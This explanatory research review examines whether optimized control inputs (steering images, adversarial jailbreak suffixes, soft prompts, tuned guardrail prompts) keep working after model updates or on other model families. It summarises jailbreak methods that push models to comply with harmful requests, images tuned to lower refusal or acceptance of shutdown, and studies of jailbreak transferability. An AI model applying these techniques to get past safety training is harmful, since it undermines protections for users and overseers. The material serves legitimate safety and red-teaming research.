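# Do Tuned Control Inputs Survive Model Updates and Transfer Across Model Families?

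## Fixed inputs that control a model, and the ways the model changes

A control artifact is a fixed input, made once and reused, that shifts an AI model's behaviour in a chosen direction. It can be an image, a string of odd-looking text, a paragraph of instructions or a list of numbers. Engineers make one by searching for an input that produces the behaviour they want in one particular model, the source model, without changing the model itself. Both safety tools and attacks are made this way. It is an open question how the artifact affects a target model, meaning any other model it is later used on.

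Suppose a team runs a support assistant on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. To make the assistant refuse harmful requests more reliably, the team attaches one optimized image to every conversation. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) tuned such an image for Idefics2, an open model with eight billion weights, and raised the model's refusal score from 52.0 to 94.0 out of 100. A system prompt (written instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation) raised it only to 83.2. The model's results on 14,000 unrelated exam questions did not change with the image attached.

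Anyone can keep a copy of Idefics2, because its weights are public, but customers of a commercial provider lose access to a model when the provider retires it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after it notified developers, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 in its place. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A team that tuned an image for a retired model has to find out whether the image has any effect on the replacement, and often it has little.

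### Optimizing the input while the weights stay frozen

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a table that holds one for every vocabulary entry. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from the ones before it. The model uses the last activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine the embeddings, activations and probabilities for a given sequence of tokens.

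In many vision-language models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small connector converts those into a form that the language model can take in alongside word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, receives each image as 576 vectors, and Idefics2 receives it as 64 (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025, *VISOR++*).

To train a model, developers define a loss, a number that is low when the output is what they want. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Developers compute the gradient, adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeat this many times.

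Nothing restricts the calculation to weights. An engineer can just as well compute the gradient with respect to the pixels of an image, hold every weight still, and nudge the pixels. In general form:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in X} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(M_{\theta}(x, p_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $M_{\theta}$ is the model with its weights $\theta$, which never change during the search. The $p_i$ are sample requests, the $y_i$ are the results the engineer wants for them, and $L$ is the loss. $X$ is the set of inputs the search may consider, for instance all images of a certain size or all strings of 20 tokens. The search returns $x^{*}$, the best input it could find. (In practice it rarely finds the true minimum, only something good enough.)

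The loss depends on the weights $\theta$, so changing them makes it a different function of $x$. The old $x^{*}$ is not guaranteed to still score well.

### Five kinds of artifact

The image in the opening case is a **steering image**, which grew out of an older technique, the steering vector. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on contrasting pairs of answers, such as a refusal and a compliant reply, and take the difference between the activations. Adding this difference to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. This requires access to the model's internals on every request. Phute and Balakrishnan need that access only while they tune the image. They minimise the squared distance between the activations that the image produces and those that a neutral image plus the steering vector would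 have produced. Anyone can then submit the finished image file through an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) that accepts pictures.

An **adversarial image** is tuned to produce a chosen answer, without regard to the model's intermediate activations. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, chose a set of harmful requests with a target response for each, and adjusted the pixels until the frozen model gave those responses a high probability. An ordinary API user can submit this kind of image too. In both cases, the receiving system will resize the image to its own format before passing it to the vision encoder, so the pixels that arrive may differ slightly from the ones the engineer tuned.

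Text is harder to search than images because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore used gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then tried those and kept the best. They were searching for an **adversarial suffix**, a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request. Their loss is low when the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish, but it is still text, so any API will accept it. A model with a different tokenizer will split the same characters into different tokens.

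The same methods can also be used for defence. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) optimized a string using a loss that is low when the model refuses despite an added jailbreak, an input meant to get around safety training. The operator appends the finished string to incoming requests. Zhou, Li and Wang report that it also protects GPT-4, a closed model whose gradients outsiders cannot compute.

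A **soft prompt** consists of learned vectors rather than text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few of these vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's text and used gradient updates to train only the vectors. For an 11-billion-weight version of T5, a Google language model, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers. The vectors don't correspond to actual words, and the researchers mostly could not interpret them.

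API users normally cannot submit a soft prompt, because the API takes text and does the embedding lookup itself. People who run their own server with vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, can turn on a setting that lets the server accept raw vectors. The vLLM manual page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine.

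The last kind is the **optimized readable prompt**, which consists of ordinary-language instructions that an automatic search has improved using a model's scores. *p1* (2026) describes the typical method: a language model proposes changes to the prompt, sometimes after reading written feedback on what went wrong, and the best-scoring versions go on to the next round. Several safety tools work this way. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers system prompts that turn a general-purpose model into a filter that answers BLOCK or ALLOW. The goal of the search is to let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks under a fixed limit. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) extends the search to combinations of safety prompts and content filters.

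Any API user can submit a readable prompt and also tune one, because the search needs only scores. The gradient methods above need the source model's weights, so anyone who wants to use a gradient-tuned input on a closed model has to tune it on an open one and hope it transfers.

### From rounding errors to a different developer

"The model changed" can mean very different things. The table runs roughly from slight to drastic.

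| Change | What someone does | What the old and new model still share |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply | Everything except rounding errors |
| Further training | Continues the same training for more steps or with more data | Architecture, tokenizer, and weights that have drifted from a common point |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model on a narrower set of examples, for a skill or a style | The same, though the training now pulls towards a new goal |
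| Merging and pruning | Combines the weights of several related models, or deletes weights that seem to matter little | A common ancestor and most of the architecture |
| Retraining from another random seed | Repeats the whole training from different random starting weights | Architecture, tokenizer and data, but no weights |
| New version | Releases a successor with new data and often a new design | Some data and methods; outsiders seldom know which |
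| Another family | Switches to a different developer's model | Perhaps some public training text |

A descendant model is made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization. The important distinction in the table is probably between descendants and the models in the lower rows, because a model trained from another seed has learned its internal vectors from scratch.

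The order reflects how much the two models have in common, not how much damage was measured. The damage need not follow this order exactly. A long fine-tuning run can move the weights further than a short run of extra training, and crude quantization can do more damage than a light fine-tune.

Researchers have created some of these changes deliberately. Schaeffer and colleagues compared vision-language models that started from identical weights and then differed in one respect, such as extra training data or more passes over the same data. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, trained two further copies of a T5 model from other random seeds, which isolates the effect of the weights from the effects of design and data. They also explain that developers keep replacing models because new facts emerge, words change meaning,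 and researchers find better architectures and training methods.

Most model retirements by commercial providers fall in the second-to-last row. Fine-tuning a model doesn't prevent its retirement, at least at OpenAI, which shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model.

Families are less clearly defined for vision-language models because developers assemble these models from parts. LLaVA-1.5 joins the vision encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna, while Idefics2 joins the encoder SigLIP to the language model Mistral. Two models can share an encoder but have unrelated language models, or the reverse.

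### Universality, transfer and retained effect

People often confuse universality with transfer. An artifact is *universal* if it works for many requests on the same model. It *transfers* if it also works, without further tuning, on a target model. An artifact can have either property without the other. For example, the images that Schaeffer and colleagues made worked across many requests on the models they were tuned on, but mostly failed on others.

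Suffixes are not automatically universal either. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports results for suffixes that were each tuned for a single request and then applied to 29 others. They worked 51.3% of the time on the open model Mistral-7B, but less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Zou and colleagues instead tuned one suffix on 25 requests at once, and it worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B. The set-ups differ in other ways, but tuning on many requests probably explains most of the gap.

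The standard measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the adversarial input produces the unwanted behaviour. On its own, this rate can overstate the input's effect, because models sometimes misbehave without it. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests when no suffix was added.

Retained effect corrects for this. It is the artifact's gain over baseline on the target, divided by its gain over baseline on the source:

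$$R = \frac{T_{\text{with}} - T_{\text{without}}}{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, an image raises the source model's refusal rate from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points, and the target model's from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points. The retained effect is 15/60, or 25%. Dividing 35 by 80 without subtracting the baselines would give 44%, which overstates how much of the effect survived.

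The term is not standard, and the figure usually has to be calculated from before-and-after scores that researchers published for other purposes. It can be negative, if the artifact has the opposite effect on the target, and it can exceed 100%. It is also not meaningful when the source gain is tiny. When Phute and Balakrishnan tried to make Idefics2 more sycophantic (readier to agree with a user who is wrong), the score rose only from 75.5 to 75.6, and a gain of 0.1 is too small to divide by usefully. A similar problem arises when the target already refuses 95% of harmful requests, because no artifact can raise that rate by more than five points.

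### What counts as a success

The bigger difficulty is that studies define attack success differently. Some count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others ask a second model to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attack testing and ran eight of their evaluators on identical outputs. On the same 1,040 responses to suffix attacks, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. The cutoff also changed the result. With one judge's five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

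In the best case, evaluator errors cancel out of retained effect. Subtracting the baselines removes false alarms if the evaluator adds the same number on both models, and the division removes the effect of missed successes if it misses the same fraction on both. But evaluators do not err equally on different models, and arithmetic on the totals cannot correct for that. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that their human annotator did not count, nearly all of them refusals, while another classifier missed 16 of that model's 26 real successes. Llama-3 therefore looked weaker than Llama-2 under the first classifier and stronger under the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a starker reversal, in which one attack scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under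 a ChatGPT judge.

Reported success rates also depend on how repeated tries are counted. Zou and colleagues report a rate of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 for a single suffix, and 86.6% when a request counts as a success if any of several suffixes works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the rate can drop sharply as the number of times an attack must succeed rises from 1 to 10, because lucky hits no longer count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state which of these measures they used, and distinguish a non-refusal from an answer that would help someone do harm.

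Steering studies often use answer probabilities instead. For each test item, Phute and Balakrishnan took two possible answers, one refusing and one complying, and computed the refusal's share of their combined probability. The score is the average of these shares, so the 94.0 in the opening case does not mean that Idefics2 refused 94% of requests. An image that moves a typical item from 55% to 90% raises the score a lot, even though refusal was already the more likely answer. Such probabilities are not always available for closed models, so in the follow-up work Balakrishnan and Phute counted how often the behaviour appeared in those models' answers. The measure therefore changes between source and target within a single study. Differences in measurement alone could explain retained effects of 25% in one paper and 35% in another, but probably not 5% and 80%.

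## Why an input tuned on one model can fail on another that behaves alike

Two models can give the same answer to every request and still react differently to the same control artifact when that artifact bypasses the ordinary input. Unlike suffixes and images, steering vectors and soft prompts use the model's own internal format, which two models need not share.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026, first circulated in October 2025) builds a general theory of transfer on this difference. According to the theory, changes to the raw input transfer readily between models, while changes to internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations happen to be aligned.

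### One function, two internal formats

The argument starts with a very small model. It turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and combines them using a weight vector $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Let a higher output mean more of some unwanted behaviour, and call any increase "harm".

Now build a second model out of the first. Pick a matrix $Q$ that can be inverted, store every representation as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and compensate by changing the weights to $Q^{\top}w$. The two changes cancel:

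$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

Nobody could tell these models apart by comparing their answers.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\eta$. Both models compute the same function $f$ of the input, so the change does the same harm to both, $f(x+\eta)-f(x)$, regardless of how each model stores information.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation. In the first model the output becomes $w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta)$, so the harm is $w\cdot\delta$. In the second model the output becomes

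$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

and the harm is $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The attack does equal harm to both models only if $w\cdot(Q\delta)=w\cdot\delta$, which for most choices of $Q$ is false.

For example, one model might represent an input as (3, 5) and output the first number, 3. A second model might store the same numbers in the opposite order, (5, 3), and output the second number, also 3. Adding (2, 0) to the representation raises the first model's output to 5 but leaves the second model's output at 3, because it changes only the number that the second model doesn't output. But an edit to the input that turns the 3 into a 4 changes both models' outputs to 4, wherever they store that number.

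The same kind of swap works in most trained networks. An engineer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. When developers train the same design twice from different random seeds, chance decides which unit does what.

Anyone who knows $Q$ can also reverse the loss. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second model instead of $\delta$ gives a harm of $(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\delta)=w\cdot\delta$, the full original effect. So a steering vector that fails on a new model may still work after it is multiplied by $Q^{-1}$. In practice, they would have to estimate $Q$ by running both models on the same inputs.

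### How much survives a rotation

The most harmful $\delta$ of a given length points in the same direction as $w$. Divide the harm it does to the second model by the harm it does to the first, and the length cancels:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}} = \cos\theta$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation, and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. Both models have the same baseline, so this $R$ is the retained effect in an idealised case.

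If $Q$ is a completely random rotation, then $Qw$ points in a random direction and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $1/H$. Large values are very unlikely:

$$\Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^{2}}{2}\right)$$

Many language models with seven or eight billion weights, such as Mistral-7B, use representations of 4,096 numbers. For $H=4{,}096$, the expected size of $R$ is about 0.012, so a typical attack would keep a little over 1% of its effect. The chance that $R$ reaches even 0.1 in either direction is below about 3 in a billion. $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so on half of all such targets, what remains of a steering vector for refusal would make the model very slightly less likely to refuse.

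But these numbers hold only for a random rotation, and an update rarely changes a model at random. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and adjusts them slightly. Rotating $w$ by 10 degrees keeps 98% of the effect, 30 degrees keeps 87%, and 60 degrees keeps 50%. The formula therefore allows anything from near-complete survival to near-complete failure, and predicting the outcome requires measuring the angle.

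The model is also very simple, with no further layers after the point of attack, whereas a language model may have dozens of nonlinear ones. $Q$ doesn't have to be a rotation, and if it stretches the space along $w$, the artifact has more effect on the target than on the source. The derivation proves that models with identical behaviour can respond differently to the same internal change, but experiments are needed to tell how often real models do.

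### Tests on real networks

The cleanest experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The researchers tuned universal perturbations on one classifier, changing either the pixels or the activations at an inner layer, and tried them on the others. The pixel changes worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less well. The activation changes worked just as well as the pixel changes on the source but did almost nothing on the others. Since all ten classifiers had the same design, little besides where the change was made can explain the difference.

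For language models, the researchers used soft prompts of 80 vectors, tuned to make the source model comply with harmful requests. They tested transfer among eight models, split into three groups of equal width because a model that expects vectors of 5,120 numbers cannot take vectors of 4,096. One group held an eight-billion-weight Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen3 8B. Nearly all the soft prompts failed on every model except their source. This is weaker evidence than the classifier result because the tuning was unstable. Success on the source model itself depended heavily on the random seed, and when a soft prompt barely works on its source, its failure on another model shows little about transfer.

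Text transferred better than soft prompts. The researchers tuned adversarial suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from one family and tried each suffix on 14 others, without giving any of them an image. All eight suffixes transferred to some of the targets, but success on individual targets ranged from 0 to 100%. The comparison with soft prompts is uneven for two reasons. First, the researchers tuned each suffix on two models at once, which probably favours suffixes that don't depend on the details of either. Second, the 16 vision-language models combined a few language models with three kinds of vision encoder, so some targets probably contained a close relative of a language model used in tuning. Even so, the 0% results are hard to reconcile with the idea that input changes transfer automatically.

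The same study also tested the theory's claim that aligned representations restore transfer. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets for up to 800 steps and saved a copy every 200 steps, giving 13 related models including the original. Soft prompts tuned on one of these models consistently worked on the others, and many kept their full success rate.

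They then compared the models' activations on 100 text samples. The average cosine between matching activations was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 copies (an angle of less than 26 degrees) and below 0.05 for independently developed models (close to a right angle). If the directions that matter for refusal turned no further than the typical activation, the formula would predict that soft prompts keep at least 90% of their effect when moved between copies, which fits the results.

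A second similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which samples each model places near one another, and rotating the whole space doesn't affect it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned copies, but some independent pairs also reached 0.99. The formula printed in the paper omits the usual centring step, which could inflate these figures. Those independent pairs seem to resemble the two models in the derivation, which arrange the same material similarly but in unrelated directions. If so, a team that wants to reuse a steering vector or soft prompt should check the cosine rather than rely on a high CKA score.

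### An image is an input too

The theory was meant to explain why adversarial images tuned on one vision-language model mostly fail on others, while text attacks often transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that images act like representation-space attacks. Text enters through a "shared, discrete tokenizer", while each model passes images through its own connector. Developers train each connector separately, so it produces vectors in its own format.

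The algebra does not support this as it stands. An image is a raw input, so two vision-language models that computed the same function from pixels to answers would share every image attack, however differently their connectors encoded the image. In the derivation, the second model's weights undo the effect of the matrix $Q$, and a language model trained along with its connector can compensate for the connector's format in the same way. The format problem arises only when someone transfers the connector's *output* to another model, which does not happen when someone submits an image file.

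"Shared tokenizer" also overstates what the models have in common for text inputs. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models each have their own tokenizer, so they share only the characters of the text.

The explanation also requires the models to compute different functions, at least for the strange images that optimization produces. This is quite plausible, because developers train connectors on ordinary pictures. That training pushes two models towards the same description of a photograph of a dog, but it hardly constrains how either responds to an image unlike anything in the training data. In practice, "behaves alike" usually means only that the models agree on ordinary images, since nobody tests them on every possible arrangement of pixels.

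One of the study's own experiments points the same way. Instead of tuning pixels, the researchers tuned the vectors that come *out* of the connector, against the language model alone, and these attacks did transfer to other models. They also measured how similarly pairs of vision-language models represented 100 small test images. Just after the connector no two models were similar, but models built on a common language model had become highly similar by the last layer. The differences that block image attacks therefore seem to arise between the pixels and the language model. (The transfer of tuned vectors does sit awkwardly with the failed soft prompts, unless the language models involved were relatives, which is likely.)

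### Fragile features that classifiers share

Long before anyone built vision-language models, researchers debated why image classifiers with similar training agree or disagree about a tuned image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known answer. It proposes that images contain patterns that predict the right label but go unnoticed by people, and that a tiny change can flip some of these patterns. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including the fragile ones. An adversarial image exploits those fragile patterns, and it fools a second classifier because that classifier learned the same patterns from the same kind of data.

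In their main experiment, they took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that an existing classifier would mistake it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog with invisible alterations was now labelled "cat", so to a human the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still scored 63.3% on normal, correctly labelled test photographs when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all pictures of a given class were assigned the same wrong class. Guessing would score 10%, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

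To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five different model designs on the second version of the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by adversarial images made to fool the original classifier.

Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that, in the version with random labels, ordinary visible features that slipped into the alterations could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This objection is weaker for the fixed-shift version, where the visible features all point to the wrong answer.

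Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that fool one classifier and almost no other. Nakkiran optimized each image to fool the source network while ten sister networks still classified it correctly, then tested the images on a freshly trained network of the same design that was not used in the search. With the change to each pixel capped, as is standard, ordinary adversarial images fooled the source 99.6% of the time and the fresh network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's images fooled the source 98.6% of the time and the fresh network 0.8% of the time.

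Under 1% of these changes to raw pixels transferred, even though the networks had the same design, data and task. Input changes can therefore transfer as poorly as representation changes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that it also supports their view that images without shared features fail both to transfer and to teach a classifier the real classes. A classifier trained on these images scored only 2.5% on normal test pictures.

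In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested how often attacks exploit unshared features without being designed to. They trained four sister networks for each classifier they attacked and measured how much each successful adversarial image changed the sisters' predictions. When pixels could change by up to 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of the images barely changed those predictions. At 8 steps, the figure was 0.2%. It seems that small changes often exploit a quirk of one set of weights, while a search with more room mostly finds shared features because they give it a stronger gradient to follow.

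Adversarial images that depend on one model's quirks are also easily disrupted by small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts to their adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images still produced the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Images built by Nakkiran's method, which depend on such quirks, did so 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to their true label. Such an image may therefore stop working even on the same model if a server resizes or crops it differently.

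### When networks agree on the task and disagree on attacks

The shared-features account doesn't specify what "the same features" means inside a network. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a testable answer. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this overlap by slightly changing several seemingly irrelevant inputs that together push the network over a decision boundary.

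In the linear model, the best attack on each input depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Rotating all the directions together preserves every dot product, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best attacks, which agrees with the earlier derivation. But networks whose features overlap in different patterns need different attacks, even if both perform well.

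The experiment used toy networks that compress seven numbers into two and then have to identify which of the seven was largest. The researchers trained copies from different seeds and compared 45 pairs of copies for each kind of training data. When the seven numbers varied independently, each copy arranged the seven directions representing them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data linked the numbers in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all seven, every copy learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

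The 5% case counts against any simple rule that input attacks transfer. The networks in these experiments had the same design and the same kind of data, they solved their task with over 95% accuracy, and the attacker changed only the raw input. But nothing in the data led them to arrange their features alike. Real photographs do constrain the arrangement, because cats look more like dogs than like trucks. In image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different seeds, the patterns of overlap between classes correlated at 0.80 or higher. That may be why ordinary adversarial images transfer so well between classifiers, and it suggests that transfer should drop wherever the training data doesn't constrain how a model arranges its features.

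Similarity seems to matter for text attacks as well. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma lines and compared all 380 ordered pairs. They measured similarity by how often two models agree on which harmless prompts are each other's nearest neighbours. Like CKA, this measure ignores rotation. Whenever two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. Results varied widely among dissimilar pairs.

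Their score measures how well one model predicts the other, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a high success rate. Similar models might also share safety training that produces the same pattern. Angell and colleagues partly addressed this second concern by training some models to imitate others' answers to harmless instructions. The imitators became more similar to the models they copied, and jailbreaks made for the imitators then worked better on the copied models, even though the training included none of the copied models' answers to harmful requests.

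The type of text matters too. In a later version of this work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) report that prompts asking the model to play a persona transfer far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Most models have learned to interpret a persona in roughly the same way, because persona prompts use ordinary language, which is common in their training data. How models handle a cipher varies more from one model to another.

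### What each account predicts about updates

The argument from internal formats implies that soft prompts and steering vectors should survive quantization and light fine-tuning, lose strength gradually as further training rotates the model's internal directions, and fail on a model retrained from another seed, even if it has the same design, data and test scores. They should fail just as badly on a model from another family, and they can't be applied at all if that model has a different width. An engineer with both sets of weights can estimate the damage in advance by running a few hundred ordinary inputs through both models and comparing the activations.

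The shared-features account, which concerns images and text, predicts nearly the opposite for a new seed. Retraining on the same data should leave most of these inputs working, because the new model will learn the same fragile patterns. New training data should make more of them fail, and so should any training that stops the model from relying on those patterns. Crawford and colleagues measured the effect of such training on CIFAR-10 classifiers. After adversarial training, in which the developer trains on attacked images with their correct labels, an attacker needed pixel changes about four times as large to manipulate the features.

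An artifact that depends on one model's quirks is the least likely to keep working on another model. It should fail on a new seed, and possibly after a modest fine-tune. There is some indirect evidence that fine-tuning could break it. When Crawford and colleagues used a training method that favours weights whose close neighbours also perform well, the share of quirk-based images at 3 steps fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. This suggests that the quirks are tied to exact weight values, though the experiment did not test an updated model.

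In Nakkiran's experiments, the search method determined whether the input it found relied on features shared across models or on a quirk of one model. A team that tunes an image or suffix on one model can't tell from its success there which kind it has found. Testing the input on a second model, or on a slightly fine-tuned copy of the first, would be an easy way to find out.

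## Images made to imitate steering vectors

A steering image has to produce certain activations, and those activations have to produce the wanted behaviour. A change to the model can prevent either step.

Phute and Balakrishnan introduced these images in August 2025 in VISOR, which tuned each image on one model and did not test it on any others. A month later, VISOR++ tuned each image on two models at once and tested it on seven more. The effect on those seven was small, and some of it probably wasn't steering.

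### From contrasting answers to a picture

The image has to reproduce the activations that a neutral image (a mid-grey square with some noise) plus a steering vector would give. Phute and Balakrishnan compute a separate vector for each layer from the contrasting answers, and the optimizer matches several layers and many questions at once:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in X} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_k} \Big\lVert h^{(k)}_{\ell}(x, p_j) - \big(h^{(k)}_{\ell}(x_0, p_j) + \lambda v_{k,\ell}\big) \Big\rVert^{2}$$

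Here $x$ is the image under construction, $x_0$ is the neutral image, and $X$ is the set of allowed images. $K$ is the number of source models, which is 1 in VISOR and 2 for the joint images in VISOR++. The $p_j$ are $N$ differently worded prompts. $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the set of layers to match in model $k$; for refusal on LLaVA-1.5, these are layers 5, 11, 13, 17 and 19. $h^{(k)}_{\ell}$ stands for the activations of model $k$ at layer $\ell$, read at the last token or last few tokens before the answer begins. $v_{k,\ell}$ is that model's steering vector for that layer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to apply it. (The actual loss also gives some layers more weight than others.)

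The formula uses separate vectors for each source model, so the two models don't need a common internal format. The picture only has to push each model along its own direction. The formula doesn't include a third model.

Phute and Balakrishnan tried to make the joint image less dependent on details in two ways. They rewrote each model's resizing step so that gradients could pass through it, because LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the 384-by-384 image to 336 by 336 and Idefics2 does not. Before each gradient calculation, they also added noise to the image and randomly rescaled its frequencies, which discourages solutions that depend on exact pixel values. The search favours images whose loss is low for both models and stays low when the image changes slightly. They hoped such images would also work on models outside the search.

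### Results on the two source models

The source models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, and the tests covered three behaviours. The refusal test has 128 requests, for example for private information or unsafe content. The sycophancy test has 50 questions. The survival instinct test has 300 questions, such as whether the model consents to a restart that would erase its memory. The score is again the average share of probability on the answer that shows the behaviour. The name "survival instinct" is misleading because a high score means that the model *accepts* being shut down, so "shutdown score" is clearer.

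On LLaVA-1.5, the joint image lowered the refusal score from 64.3 to 35.3 out of 100. The steering vector lowered it to 33.4, and an image tuned on LLaVA-1.5 alone lowered it to 41.7. On Idefics2, the joint image lowered the score from 52.0 to 29.0, again close to the vector's 30.0. A system prompt telling the model to assume that users have valid reasons raised refusal on both models instead of lowering it.

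Sycophancy was harder to change. Images tuned on a single model lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 69.1 to 39.3, but the joint image lowered it only to 62.3. The optimizer needed about ten times as many steps for this behaviour, which limited Phute and Balakrishnan's work on it.

A safety team would mostly want to push the model the other way on refusal and shutdown, towards refusing harmful requests and accepting shutdown. In that direction, a one-sentence system prompt scored higher than the joint image in three of the four cases, for example 82.4 against 79.9 for refusal on LLaVA-1.5. The exception was refusal on Idefics2, where the image scored 90.9 and the prompt 83.2.

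### Seven models outside the tuning

Phute and Balakrishnan then tested the finished images on four open and three closed models and compared the scores with those for a random image. The table gives the change in points. "Lower" and "raise" refer to the image's intended effect on the score.

| Model | Refusal, lower | Refusal, raise | Shutdown, lower | Shutdown, raise | Sycophancy, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
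| LLaVA-NeXT | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | −4.8 | 0 | −1.3 | −3.3 | +2.2 |
| llava-llama-3-8b | −2.7 | −0.8 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.7 | +2.2 | −7.6 | +0.7 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4V | −2.6 | +1.8 | −1.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT is the next release in the LLaVA line, so it should be one of the easier targets. The image lowered its refusal score by 2.7 points, about 9% of the 29.0-point drop on LLaVA-1.5. The corresponding figures are 17% for Llama-3.2-11B and 2% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

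These percentages may slightly understate how much of the effect remains on LLaVA-NeXT. Its refusal score was already 87.9 with a random image, and the same influence changes a probability less when it is close to 0 or 100. Comparing log-odds, which accounts for this, would put the retained effect nearer 20%, so most of the effect would still be lost.

Phute and Balakrishnan describe the transfer as weak but see promise in its consistent direction. They wanted to lower the score for 21 combinations of model and behaviour. The score fell in 17, did not change in three and rose in one. Chance alone would rarely produce that pattern, even allowing for the reuse of the same images and questions across models.

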